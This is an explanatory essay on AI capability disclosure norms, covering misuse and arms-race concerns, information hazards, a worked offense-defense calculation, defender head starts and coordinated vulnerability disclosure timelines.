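# How arms races and misuse concerns affect disclosure norms for AI capability research

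## What researchers can disclose about an AI capability, and to whom

AI capability research is work that enables AI systems to do new things, or to do existing things better or more cheaply. For years, machine learning researchers published most of what they found, often with the code. That practice is a disclosure norm, an expectation among researchers about what to share, with whom, and when.

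The habit has come under strain because AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, engineers can use a program that finds security holes to fix them, and criminals can use it to break in. This broad sense covers worries about foreign armies as well as fraudsters and harassers, but some definitions are narrower. The European Union counts goods, software and technology as dual-use when they have both civilian and military applications, which fits the worry about armies. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of researchers in language technology, uses the term for the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, which fits the worry about fraudsters and harassers.

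Capability disclosure covers three very different acts: telling others that an AI system can do something, telling them how it came to do it, and giving them the means to do it themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, warned that people who argue only about whether to release tend to split into two hostile camps, even though there are many other options.

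### What there is to disclose

An invented case makes the menu concrete. A laboratory trains a model that can read the code of a mail-server program, find a flaw nobody knew about and write a working attack on it, all within an hour. Thousands of hospitals run that program. The laboratory could disclose, from least to most usable:

1. That the capability exists. The laboratory announces that it has a model able to break into mail servers, and stops there.
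2. Test scores. The model got into 41 of 50 test servers, at an average cost of $90. Developers often put such figures in a system card (also called a model card), their published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.
3. The general idea. The researchers trained the model on old flaws and rewarded it each time an attack worked.
4. The full method: the data, the training steps, the settings and the computing power, in enough detail for a skilled team to repeat the work.
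5. The code, which spares that team most of the engineering.
6. Access to the model, through a website or programming interface that the laboratory runs and can monitor, limit or shut off.
7. The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines.

A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, whose developers also publish the source code, training data and everything else, from downloadable ones, whose developers usually release the weights and architecture but withhold other parts. The weights matter most for misuse, partly because a developer cannot take them back after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives three more reasons: users can readily remove the safeguards, the developer can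 no longer watch for abuse, and later improvements may make the model much more capable than it was when the developer tested it for safety.

Each of these steps can be divided further. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a system, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release and several kinds of hosted access in between. For code, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, points out that code for training a model on a single graphics chip is much less open to abuse than code that scales easily to hundreds of them.

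The Partnership on AI notes that in some cases, merely announcing a new capability could be dangerous. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, because the news gives the idea to people who had not thought of it. In a data hazard, detailed information or trained models help an adversary who already has some technical skill. In a product hazard, a finished tool helps people with hardly any skill. Avoiding an attention hazard can also prevent defenders from preparing. If a laboratory says nothing about a capability to attack mail servers, it avoids giving extortionists the idea, but hospital directors won't know they need to fund an upgrade.

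The ordering also assumes a reader without much expertise. A petty criminal can't use the full method but can do a great deal with an hour's access to the model. A competing laboratory with its own data centres may well find the method more useful than the access.

### Who could receive it

The possible recipients range from nobody to the public, with the laboratory's own government, vetted defenders (such as the maker of the mail server and a few hospital security teams) and other laboratories in between. The laboratory can choose different recipients for each thing it might disclose. It could publish the test scores, send the flaw itself to the maker of the mail server, let ten security teams use the model for three months, brief the government on the method, and keep the weights from everyone. A simple yes or no to whether it has published would therefore not be useful. Letting only selected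 users have the model, whether for a time or indefinitely, is a restricted release, and the laboratory can do this while also publishing a paper.

Researchers can also choose when to release their work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list releasing on a fixed date, releasing after an outside event (such as another group replicating the result), reviewing the decision every couple of months, and staged release, in which the developer puts out successively more powerful versions.

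Choosing whom to tell about an AI capability is hard. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually report it to whoever maintains the program, but many AI capabilities have no equivalent maintainer. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight and there is no maintainer to notify. One could tell researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, vetting them takes time, and those who fail the vetting will complain of gatekeeping. It is also hard to look for the right people without revealing that the capability exists.

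### Why openness became the default

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that norms in machine learning "strongly point towards openness", with a large share of new research going straight online, in detail ranging from rough design outlines to full source code. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that leading early researchers created this norm deliberately, so that others could evaluate each advance and the whole field could progress. Researchers left closed journals for preprints, which authors post online for free without waiting for a journal, and have defended the practice since. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against a new closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*,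 and the growing number of conferences that demanded code and data along with the paper.

Open publication lets outsiders rerun experiments, so they can catch errors and newcomers can learn how to do research. It also helps people who want to build defences against the dangers of AI, since they need to know what they are defending against.

Career incentives also favor publication. Formal publication "leads to jobs, tenure, grants, funding, citations, and prestige", according to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). A researcher who withholds a dangerous result may lose the credit to someone else, and talented young researchers may prefer an employer that publishes everything. Companies have had their own reasons to share, because a firm gains influence over the market when many others build on software it gives away.

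Openness was never total, though. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that many papers lack the detail needed to replicate them easily. Researchers already chose what to release, mostly for practical and commercial reasons. A milder preference for openness has lasted. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, a 2025 survey of machine-learning researchers, covers the related question of whether papers should be reviewed in public. Between 85 and 90% of respondents backed partly or fully open policies, but only 25 to 40%, depending on the policy, wanted them fully open.

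### Two fears

Two fears weigh against the default. One is misuse, where somebody reads the result or downloads the model and uses it to hurt people. The other is that a rival state will learn from it and catch up or pull ahead. People often cite these fears together, but they concern different readers.

Misuse could come from anyone with an internet connection. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do work that had required human labour and expertise, so that more people could carry out a given attack. The risk of misuse depends on how much skill an attacker still needs after a disclosure. Most of the danger comes from releasing the running model or the weights, because these are the easiest to use.

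A rival state is one of a few competitors with their own money, chips and engineers, so it does not need a finished tool and may need only the general idea. Even the news that an approach worked could spare its researchers months of dead ends. Concern about rivals therefore begins much nearer the top of the list, at items that would hardly help a criminal. It also makes the recipient's country the first consideration, whereas someone worried about misuse would happily give the mail-server model to a competent hospital security team in any country.

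Secrecy does not work equally well against criminals and rivals. Brundage and colleagues doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, because determined actors with enough resources can steal it, but they thought a combination of measures, including careful disclosure, could reduce the risk from less capable actors. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "defector problem", in which researchers in some places agree to hold back a line of work and those who ignore the agreement gain an edge. This makes secrecy less effective against criminals, but it may defeat the whole purpose when the concern is a rival.

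### The first proposals for new norms

The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, civil-society groups and elsewhere. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. They suggested options for study, without recommending any outright: assessing risks before publishing in sensitive areas, letting customers use a capability through a central service without seeing how it works, and sharing only with organisations that have good security and sound ethics. They also warned companies not to use misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competition. This early case for caution rested on misuse because they left out races between competing developers, which they considered a real threat that needed separate study.

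The debate over disclosure intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, had supported both restriction and openness. One principle called for restricting access where misuse would probably endanger public health or safety, and another said that AI research should remain open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya examined why sensible researchers disagreed so sharply. Some people value openness for itself, but they suggested that most of the disagreement comes from three kinds of belief. People differ on the risks, since openness may arm criminals while secrecy concentrates power in a few rich groups and nations. They also differ on whether restriction is futile because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or whether a delay gives people time to develop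 defences. Finally, they differ on whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify setting up procedures for restriction early. The question of whether restriction works looks the most tractable, because other fields have tried delaying disclosure and recorded the results.

Crootof, a law professor, proposed ten factors for researchers to weigh, including the size and likelihood of the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and what society would lose if the work stayed hidden. A laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't undo publication, which favours withholding. However, that argument applies to every result, and anyone who followed it strictly would publish nothing. To guard against pretexts, Crootof suggested that a laboratory that withholds a system should still describe what it can do and explain the decision, so that others can judge the reasons.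 She left open who should weigh the factors, and listed candidates from the research team itself to an international body.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, ran the first large trial of a disclosure requirement in 2020. Every submitted paper had to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses all 1,898 statements. The requirement was a weak curb on disclosure because it applied only once the research was finished and asked authors to add information rather than withhold it. For 2021 the organisers introduced a checklist that covered societal impact, reproducibility and research ethics.

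The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in May 2021, two for each of three audiences:

- Individual researchers should report more in their papers (what the work contributes, what might follow from it, how much computing power it took) and make talk about consequences normal.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier and commend people who spot bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for evaluating papers by their risk.

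Nearly all of this increases disclosure. According to the white paper, conferences would rarely need to withhold anything if teams dealt with risks early. Concerns about misuse and arms races can conflict over whether to disclose computing power. The figure helps a risk assessor estimate who could afford to copy the work, but it would also help a rival budget for copying it.

Almost all these schemes let researchers, their employers or publication venues decide what to disclose and to whom. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead proposes that regulators administer tiers of access based on what each user wants to use the system for.

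### What researchers say they support

A strong majority of AI and machine-learning researchers think that institutions in their field should check work for potential harms before publication. Agreement was highest in a smaller, more specialised group. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should review research internally before publishing it. The team had picked people for their expertise in safety and governance, so their answers are weak evidence of what the ordinary author of a machine-learning paper thinks.

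The same experts were much less sure about whom to notify than about having someone review a result first. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), notifying other laboratories scored 0.4, the lowest of all 50 practices in the survey. Notifying a state before deploying a model scored 0.9, also among the bottom five.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey of researchers who had published AI papers. Malicious use was the most common answer when respondents were asked for the one thing that most worried them, but only 10.6% named it.

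Researchers who worry about misuse don't reliably act to prevent it, either. In spring 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology and got 48 complete responses, too few for precise percentages. About 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse of their own work, 31.8% answered that they did nothing, which was the most common response.

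## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Researchers need more than a concern about misuse to decide which results to withhold. Most research is of no use to criminals, and some results that would help them would help their targets more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. General ideas may be dangerous as well as detailed data. A well-prepared developer, for example, may need no guidance beyond the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also create a risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one.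 Clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is valuable.

Bostrom's categories also distinguish fear of a rival from fear of misuse. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens a particular opponent, while a development hazard arises when a technology lends itself to severe accidents or to abuse by many kinds of people. He catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge.

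Soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compared how much publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people who would protect against that misuse.

### What attackers gain

Publication gives nothing to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover the knowledge independently or get it from other attackers. But criminals have a reason not to share a secret flaw, since each extra user makes it more likely that somebody will notice and repair it.

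Attackers have more routes to the capabilities of a withheld AI model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, comparable releases by competitors or foreign developers, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. In Commey's model, each additional route shortens the average wait. If each of three independent routes would take three years on average, an attacker pursuing all of them waits one year on average.

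Attackers also have to notice a paper, understand it, and have the computers and staff to apply it.

More skilled attackers can make better use of published research, but they are also more likely to have discovered it themselves. If the laboratory published the full training method for the hypothetical model that breaks into mail servers, a major intelligence agency would probably have worked it out already, and a fraudster who can't program would gain nothing from it. The readers who would gain most are somewhere in between, perhaps a ransomware gang with four good engineers and some rented computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the Goldilocks zone.

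The lower edge of the zone depends on the form of disclosure. If the laboratory releases the weights with a simple interface, the zone also includes the fraudster. Commey treats such opportunistic attackers as having almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of its usefulness.

Arguments about publication can easily focus on the least and most capable attackers and miss those in between. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) defends the public release of a "swarm-attack framework" meant to let outsiders evaluate AI systems independently. It accepts that lack of expertise is a real barrier for the median attacker, and argues that well-resourced attackers could assemble most of the framework themselves. These points may both be true, but an attacker who could run the framework and not build it would still gain a lot from its release. *Toward a Threat Actor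 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling the likely attackers before releasing open weights, which seems a sensible way to identify this middle group.

### What defenders gain

Whether publication helps defenders also depends on what they already know and whether they can use the information. If the maker of a mail server already knows about a flaw, publishing it doesn't help the maker fix it. A security bulletin doesn't help a hospital whose one overworked technician doesn't read such bulletins.

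Defenders have more to do than attackers, though, so Shevlane and Dafoe add three further factors: how many people and how much money publication brings to the search for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread it to everyone who needs it. A defender's failure at any stage wastes the work done at the others, while an attacker can profit from a single unrepaired server.

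Publishing an attack doesn't automatically lead people to work on solutions. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks more than papers on defences. It also gives the opposing view, that defenders may need more attack research while the threats are still poorly understood. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 72% justified the work by citing a shortage of security testers or a wish to make security testing more widely available, but only 31% mentioned any countermeasures, mostly in brief and generic terms. Many authors expected their work to help defenders but left most of the defensive work to others.

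### Why AI research differs from a software flaw

Computer security researchers have long published software flaws, usually after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed concepts and conclusions from this field. They write that disclosing software flaws "often favours defence", but that researchers cannot assume the same of AI research.

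The typical software flaw has all the features that make disclosure useful to defenders. There is an obvious person to tell, and the report identifies the code that needs changing. A fix is usually possible, and the software's maker can send it to millions of machines for almost nothing. A paper on an AI capability, by contrast, may explain how to build a tool without giving any hint of how to stop it.

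The misuses that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind are hard to defend against. Nobody can issue a patch for fake video. An airport that wants to stop hostile drones has to buy equipment and train staff. When a government uses facial recognition against a vulnerable population, the defenders are the people under surveillance, and they can't change their faces.

*Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (Kaufman, 2023) lists habits that are good practice in computer security but would be bad practice in biosecurity. For example, people who work in computer security write detailed accounts of how they found a flaw, partly to teach others to find similar ones, but nobody should write such an account of how they found a way to make a pathogen deadlier. Kaufman had worked in biosecurity for only about a year and had picked up some computer security as a software engineer.

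Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think much of the case for openness carries over to AI. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hiding a flaw does not fix it, and relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of safety. On misuse, they point to encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which security researchers defended because the features that shelter criminals also protect dissidents and journalists.

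Their argument works best for weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as bias or the leaking of private training data, where a developer can address the problem. They concede that even then it may be unclear whether to notify the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. The argument is weaker for a capability that people can use against third parties who have no say in its design. They call the parallel with privacy tools limited, and note that computer security has no equivalent of the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence.

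A model that finds software flaws falls between these cases. Software makers can repair the flaws it finds, so publishing those flaws may favour defence. Publishing the model or its training method is a separate decision, because it helps readers find flaws nobody has reported yet.

### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows how the factors interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not Shevlane and Dafoe's own formula. Let p be the chance that attackers would have the knowledge without publication, and a the chance that they can use it. The harm that publication adds is then

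(1 − p) × a.

For defenders, q is the chance that they would have the knowledge anyway, d the chance that they can use it, and f the share of exposed systems that they repair in time. The harm that publication averts is

(1 − q) × d × f.

| Case | p | a | q | d | f | Added harm | Averted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
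| Weakness in encryption | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| The same weakness, with attackers about to find it | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The researcher should publish the software flaw but withhold the encryption weakness, mainly because so few systems would be safe in time. Replacing a widely used form of encryption means changing browsers, bank systems, chips and equipment that no one has touched for years. With the other figures unchanged, publication would do more good than harm only if defenders could repair about two-thirds of those systems in time. This case became much less hypothetical in 2026, when researchers withheld code-breaking results obtained with AI.

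The last row changes only p, the probability that attackers find the weakness themselves. Once p passes about 0.93, publishing becomes the better choice, because withholding the finding protects almost nobody and leaves defenders without a warning.

The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of publication, because it counts harm as averted even when no attacker would have learned of the problem. A stricter version compares total harm, which is a × (1 − d × f) if the researcher publishes and p × a × (1 − q × d × f) if not. The encryption case then switches at about 0.96, so silence is still very slightly better at 0.95. The software case also becomes more sensitive to p, since publishing is better only if p is above roughly a third. How often attackers rediscover flaws, which researchers have measured for software, therefore matters even in the easy case.

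A rival state mainly affects p, because a state with skilled cryptographers and plenty of computing power may well find the weakness itself. Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model. In that case, withholding the model does not reduce the state's ability and may deprive defenders of a tool, so the case for withholding has to rest on other attackers and on irreversible losses.

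Whether to publish can still depend on those other attackers. Suppose the rival state has p = 0.95 and a = 0.9, while a criminal gang has p = 0.05 and a = 0.5. Publication adds 0.045 for the state and 0.475 for the gang. A general statement that "our adversaries already have this" overlooks the gain to the gang. Commey recommends estimating the added capability for each group separately, by multiplying its usefulness to that group by the chance that the group would still lack it at a given date. This is close to the first expression above, but it also lets p grow over time.

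Researchers do reason in these terms. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how manipulators can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. It justifies publication by arguing that companies already sell such manipulation (a high *p*) and that the measurements help defenders more than would-be manipulators, who can buy the know-how. The researchers withheld their templates for generating content, whose release would have raised *a*.

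### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

When Shevlane and Dafoe consider what attackers would learn even if a finding went unpublished, they count only discovery "outside of the scientific community", not the chance that another scientist will publish. They therefore exclude from the decision a researcher's possible reasoning that keeping a dangerous finding secret is pointless because another group will publish it within the year.

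If a rival group is likely to publish the same finding, the first researcher's decision matters less, but the better choice stays the same, because the rival's paper would inform both attackers and defenders just as well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody else publishes the encryption weakness. The harm that the first researcher's publication adds falls from 0.54 to 0.054, and the harm that it averts falls from 0.04 to 0.004. Both shrink by the same factor, so publication still does more harm than good.

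Expecting someone else to publish can still change what people do, because it reduces the rewards of publishing less than it reduces the added harm. Suppose five laboratories can each find the weakness, and each values the credit for being first at 0.1 on the same scale. A laboratory that thinks it is alone compares 0.14 in benefits with 0.54 in harm and keeps quiet. If it thinks another will almost certainly publish, it compares about 0.10 with 0.05 and publishes. If all five reason this way, they all publish, and each one's expectation about the others proves correct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of the same loop among companies, where each behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

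So the exclusion holds up, at least for the balance between attackers and defenders. There are two qualifications:

- The other group might publish something worse, such as a working tool with no warning to anyone. A careful early paper could then be the safer choice.
- The argument has more force once the general benefits of a result come in. If the danger will arrive next month regardless, a month's delay to a useful medical application may be a bad trade.

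A norm against publishing also depends on the least cautious laboratory following it. The more groups decide separately, the more likely it is that one underestimates the danger and publishes, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

A different claim is that the capability is already available, which developers can check because it concerns the present. In discussions of open weights, marginal risk means the risk a release adds beyond that of existing alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

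Judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing alternatives, can miss how much total risk grows as those alternatives improve. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before together raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" when developers justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many organisations nevertheless increasingly rely on marginal risk.

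### Sounding the alarm

Defenders sometimes know about a danger in principle and do nothing. Publication can then help by convincing them that it is real.

Hall and colleagues give an example from data privacy. Companies and governments used to strip names from datasets and publish the rest, assuming nobody could tell whom the records described. Sceptics had doubted this for years when, around the 2000s, researchers identified people in published data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Organisations grew more reluctant to publish such datasets, and theorists developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning precisely about some of the risks of identifying people.

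In the worked comparison's terms, f was close to zero for people in the old datasets, since no one could take the files back. It was much higher for people whose data had not yet been released. The alarm worked because most of the potential harm lay ahead and defenders could easily stop publishing the data.

A laboratory may be able to warn people without publishing the whole result. It could announce that the encryption weakness exists, for example, and withhold the method. That might start the slow work of replacing the encryption while giving a criminal gang almost nothing to use. But the sceptics of anonymised data also gave a warning without a demonstration, and few people acted on it. The announcement is also riskier when the adversary is a rival state, which may need only the general idea.

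### Who gets it first

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares attackers and defenders after publication. Later work has put more emphasis on which side gets access first.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over a handful of software flaws, with each round representing a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch. An AI lab decides when each side gets its latest model.

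Defenders gained little from equal access. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare score barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Better tools sped up both sides, but a faster attacker could do damage for longer while users were installing the repair. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had its predecessor, the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26 and the score rose to −9.47. Giving defenders access first was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95% of simulations, depending on the model.

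The exact numbers deserve little weight. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate the two sides' success rates from test results. The best head start, about 168 days, also depends on the assumed downside of delay. The general result seems more reliable because it follows from defenders having more steps to complete.

It assumes that attackers stay a generation behind during the head start, an assumption Commey drops. If selected defenders need two years on average to put a model to use, and a sophisticated adversary needs three months to get a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working, and extending it forever barely raises that chance. But if the adversary would need five years on average to get a substitute and defenders eight months to put the model to use, then after one year an open release has added about 3.7 times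 as much capability to the adversary as to the defenders.

Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before open release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%. The comparison does not support a universal rule for releasing models.

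Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that, within six months, firms with access had more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms. The extra flaws were new discoveries, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This supports the idea of giving defenders a head start, though the number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found far more flaws than they had disclosed, so repairs may become the bottleneck.

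### What the balance leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe focus on deliberate misuse and discuss accidents only in an appendix. If a hospital installs a published diagnostic model and gets dangerous advice, there is no attacker, so one can't estimate how likely an attacker was to get the knowledge without publication. Weighing the benefits to attackers and defenders also misses structural effects, in which a result changes how people or states behave without anyone misusing it. For example, news of a breakthrough might lead two governments to spend less time on testing.

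A larger omission from the attacker–defender balance is the general benefits of science, which should be one of the main factors in deciding whether to publish. Research that slightly favours attackers may still be worth publishing if it also improves medicine or lets thousands of people check a claim. In Commey's model, such benefits matter at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access was the best policy in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of wider release were smallest, and in 6.5% when they were largest.

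*[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 forum post, praises the framework but notes that it also never explicitly mentions global catastrophic or existential risks. The post's author guesses that Shevlane and Dafoe left them out to keep a wider audience. A reader worried that such frameworks lead people to tick boxes and stop thinking about new threats. The author replied that this one is loose enough to prompt thought, and that a tick-box exercise may still be better than no thought at all.

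Research aimed at defence may also be useful for attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting software flaws may help attackers find them, and treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open problem.

Bostrom warns that secrecy can create a norm hazard, a harm that is hard to include in any such calculation. If researchers readily excuse exceptions to truthful reporting, the norm itself may weaken. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how people in secretive institutions use access to secrets for personal advancement. These people are poorly placed to judge whether the secrets are necessary.

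*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) would require committee review and a public log entry for any information-hazard exception, so that laboratories could not use the exception as cover for selective secrecy. The log would have to be vague, however, because a rival's cryptographers would learn what to work on next from an entry reading "weakness in a common encryption method, withheld".

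## How software flaws are disclosed, and what AI discovery changes

In the earlier comparison of attackers and defenders, publication was easy to justify for an ordinary software flaw. That result assumed that defenders would repair four-fifths of the exposed systems in time. Whether they do depends on who hears of the flaw first, how long the software's maker gets to fix it and how quickly users install the fix. Security researchers have a standard arrangement for handling these steps. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, and the AI company Anthropic made announcements three days apart that they were adopting much shorter timetables, and both gave AI as the reason.

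### From private report to installed fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of flawed software first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, traces the practice back three decades and credits the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University with laying much of its groundwork. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* describes how it usually goes:

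1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, either directly, through a coordinator such as CERT, or through a bug bounty programme, which pays for each valid report.
2. The finder gives the maker a fixed period to prepare a fix, often 90 days.
3. Once someone has confirmed the flaw, an authorised body reserves a CVE identifier for it, which is a number in the international list of known flaws. Large makers such as Microsoft and Huawei issue their own.
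4. The maker writes and releases the fix, often on a set date. Microsoft does this monthly and Oracle quarterly.
5. The flaw becomes public, usually together with the fix. If the maker never answers, the finder can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish anyway.
6. Users install the fix.

Nobody sets a deadline for the last step, when users install the update. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* quotes Project Zero's view that, for the end user, a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update and install it". A fix may also have to pass through several makers first. If the flaw in a mail server is in a component that another company wrote, that company has to fix it and the mail server's maker has to adopt the fix before a hospital can install anything.

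Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of the program and work it out from what changed, even if nobody has published anything about it.

### Why finders set a deadline

The deadline is a compromise between two sides of an older dispute. Supporters of full disclosure wanted finders to publish everything immediately, so that users could protect themselves and makers could not ignore the problem. Their opponents wanted finders to wait for a fix, because publishing earlier helps attackers while every system is still exposed. But without a deadline, a maker can leave a flaw unfixed for years.

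*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the bargain from the maintainers' side. Valsorda, who led the security team for the programming language Go, taught new members that people who report flaws confidentially do the project a favour. In return, the project owes them a quick answer and public credit.

Some indirect evidence that deadlines change what software makers do comes from the makers that Project Zero consulted about its new policy. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that they feared a very tight deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people, and that makers unable to meet it might give up trying. These makers have an interest in longer deadlines, but a company that ignored deadlines would have no reason to worry that they distort its priorities.

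Project Zero has also tried disclosing some details earlier. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, and hold back everything else. This was meant to alert companies further down the supply chain that a fix was coming. Willis did not expect it to help attackers.

That expectation now looks less secure. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix "just by knowing roughly what it was about". A product's name and a date are vaguer than that, so the trial may have been harmless. But the account weakens a common assumption behind partial disclosure, that it is safe to announce that something exists while withholding the details.

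### How soon attacks follow

Most published flaws have no known attacks. In the data behind *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which cover flaws published since January 2024, about 1% had known attacks within three months of publication.

Attackers who do use a published flaw tend to be quick:

- CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 attacked flaws tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026. For 36% of them the first attack came within a day of publication, and for another 27% within the week.
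- The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
- For high-severity flaws Rapid7's average was within three days, as Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports.

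These figures cover only flaws that were attacked, so they don't mean that a newly published flaw has a 71% chance of an attack within a week. Combined with the 1% figure, they suggest that attackers will use about ten of every 1,000 published flaws within three months, and six or seven of those ten within days.

Defenders are much slower with those ten. Moody's found that flaws with known attacks take a median of 87 days to be patched (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*), so the assumption that defenders repair four-fifths of systems in time is too generous for the flaws that matter most. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that Bilge and Dumitras found in 2012 that attacks on a flaw can grow by several orders of magnitude once it is public.

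Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone has published it, and keeping the flaw secret then protects only the attackers. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, identified 495 flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026. For 23.4% of them, the attacks had started on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025.

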